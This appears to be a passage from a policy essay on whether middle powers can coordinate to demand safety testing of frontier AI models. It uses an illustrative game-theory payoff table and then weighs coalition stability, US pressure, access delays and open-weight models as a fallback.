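Each member of a coalition can gain by making its own deal. Suppose countries A and B both demand testing before a developer may sell to them. If both keep the condition, the developer accepts it and each country gains $120 million a year from reduced risk. If only B drops it, the developer rewards B with cheap early access worth $150 million but refuses A's demand, and A loses $40 million by blocking the model. If both drop it, the developer has less reason to be generous, and each country gains only $30 million. The table shows these invented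 figures in millions of dollars a year.

| | B keeps the condition | B makes its own deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the condition** | A gains 120, B gains 120 | A loses 40, B gains 150 |
| **A makes its own deal** | A gains 150, B loses 40 | A gains 30, B gains 30 |

A and B each earn more by making their own deal, whatever the other does, so both end up with $30 million when they could have had $120 million. Leicht raises this problem about a more drastic proposal from two campaign groups, in which middle powers would threaten to sabotage digital infrastructure.

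Brookings offers a partial remedy for its own project, in which countries would get access to shared computing power, models and public contracts only while they kept contributing. If a similar rule in the example cut a lone defector's gain from $150 million to $100 million, a country that trusted its partner would do better by keeping the condition. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. Policy Prompt's podcast episode *The Middle Powers’ Stag Hunt* applies the same comparison to AI governance.

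On these figures, however, A should keep the condition only if it thinks B is at least 78 per cent likely to do the same. If the penalty were $100 million, 50 per cent would be enough. If a single defection can break the coalition, each extra member makes it less likely to hold. With nine partners that are each 95 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them keep the condition is 63 per cent. With three, it is 86 per cent. The EU helps because it can act as one member for 27 countries, and France can't give OpenAI a separate exemption from the AI Act.

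Middle powers have a mixed record of acting together. European leaders stood together when Donald Trump threatened Greenland, and he gave up his demand for ownership, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. But the threat to a neighbour's territory gave them a much stronger motive than AI testing would. The article finds more cases of weakness than of defiance, and says that Brazil, India and South Africa question Canada's claim to lead.

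Washington can also reward countries that stay out of a middle-power testing coalition. It runs Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership that the EU joined in June 2026 after France opposed it. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling governments that they can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a testing coalition. It is not known whether Washington sent the letter.

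Governments could test a coalition by starting with public contracts. The EU, Japan and South Korea could all refuse to buy untested frontier models from the same date, without having to impose a general ban. They would learn how well the coalition holds when a developer offered one of them early access in return for a waiver.

### Do safety demands reduce access?

Europe's late product launches give Leicht's argument some support, but most of the delays concerned privacy or competition rules and lasted less than a year. Neither of the larger losses of access in 2026, under the June directive and at AISI in September, was a response to an ally's safety demands.

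Canada raised safety and access with Anthropic at the same meeting and later got access to Mythos. But answering Evan Solomon's questions about dangerous users would have required little of Anthropic, so the case doesn't show that a company would tolerate a tougher demand.

The answer probably depends most on how much a safety term would disrupt a model's release. A developer can share a model with a testing institute during its own final weeks of testing, with little effect on the launch date. But a government that wants the legal power to halt a release has to accept some loss of access, because using that power would also keep the model from hospitals and businesses.

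A government can ask for safety testing and access in the same agreement. A developer could promise to give AISI a new model four weeks before launch, and to give British hospitals and utilities the finished product on the same day as American customers. Britain would also need a standing assurance from the US government that export controls won't apply to the early model or the finished product. Chip-supplying countries could ask for the same assurance in return for continuing to supply chips.

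Launch dates over the next two years should provide better evidence of whether safety rules reduce access. The EU has had legal power over frontier models since August 2026, while Britain has none. If new models regularly reach Britain months before the EU, and developers blame the AI Act rather than privacy or competition law, safety rules do reduce access. If the dates are similar, Leicht's trade-off is small for the terms the EU now enforces.

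### Are open-weight models a good enough fallback?

A government risks less in a dispute with American developers if it can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a group of countries able to switch to such models could demand better terms from the superpowers. Many users have already switched. Akimitsu found that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. But OpenRouter is only one platform, and its customers may be unusually sensitive to price.

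Leicht doubts that open models are a reliable substitute. They are usually a generation behind, and he points out that newer techniques need a lot of computing power each time someone uses a model, so a model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models once other countries depended on them, and the models those countries had already downloaded would gradually fall behind. The Indian Express' *Don’t bet on an AI trickle-down* warns that Washington could end up rationing India's access to AI while Beijing courts the country.

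Evidence from cyber security is mixed on whether other developers can catch up with the leaders. Mythos clearly beat its nearest rival in AISI's simulated attack, but Anthropic itself says Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws that had alarmed Washington in June. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) leaves the question open. In one of its four scenarios, training becomes cheap and more companies catch up, while in another, each new generation needs more money and computing power than the last.

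An open model is a better fallback in a dispute over access than in one over safety. If a ministry drops an American model because its developer refused a test, and adopts a Chinese open model instead, the American model remains untested, and criminals can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards.

Governments could measure how much they would lose by switching. In the earlier example, a confrontation with every American developer made sense only if a substitute recovered more than 70 per cent of the models' $2 billion annual value. Hospitals, tax offices and power companies could run the best open model beside their usual one for a few weeks, then compare errors, costs and staff time. Governments would have to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models, because a fallback that is adequate this year may not be next year.
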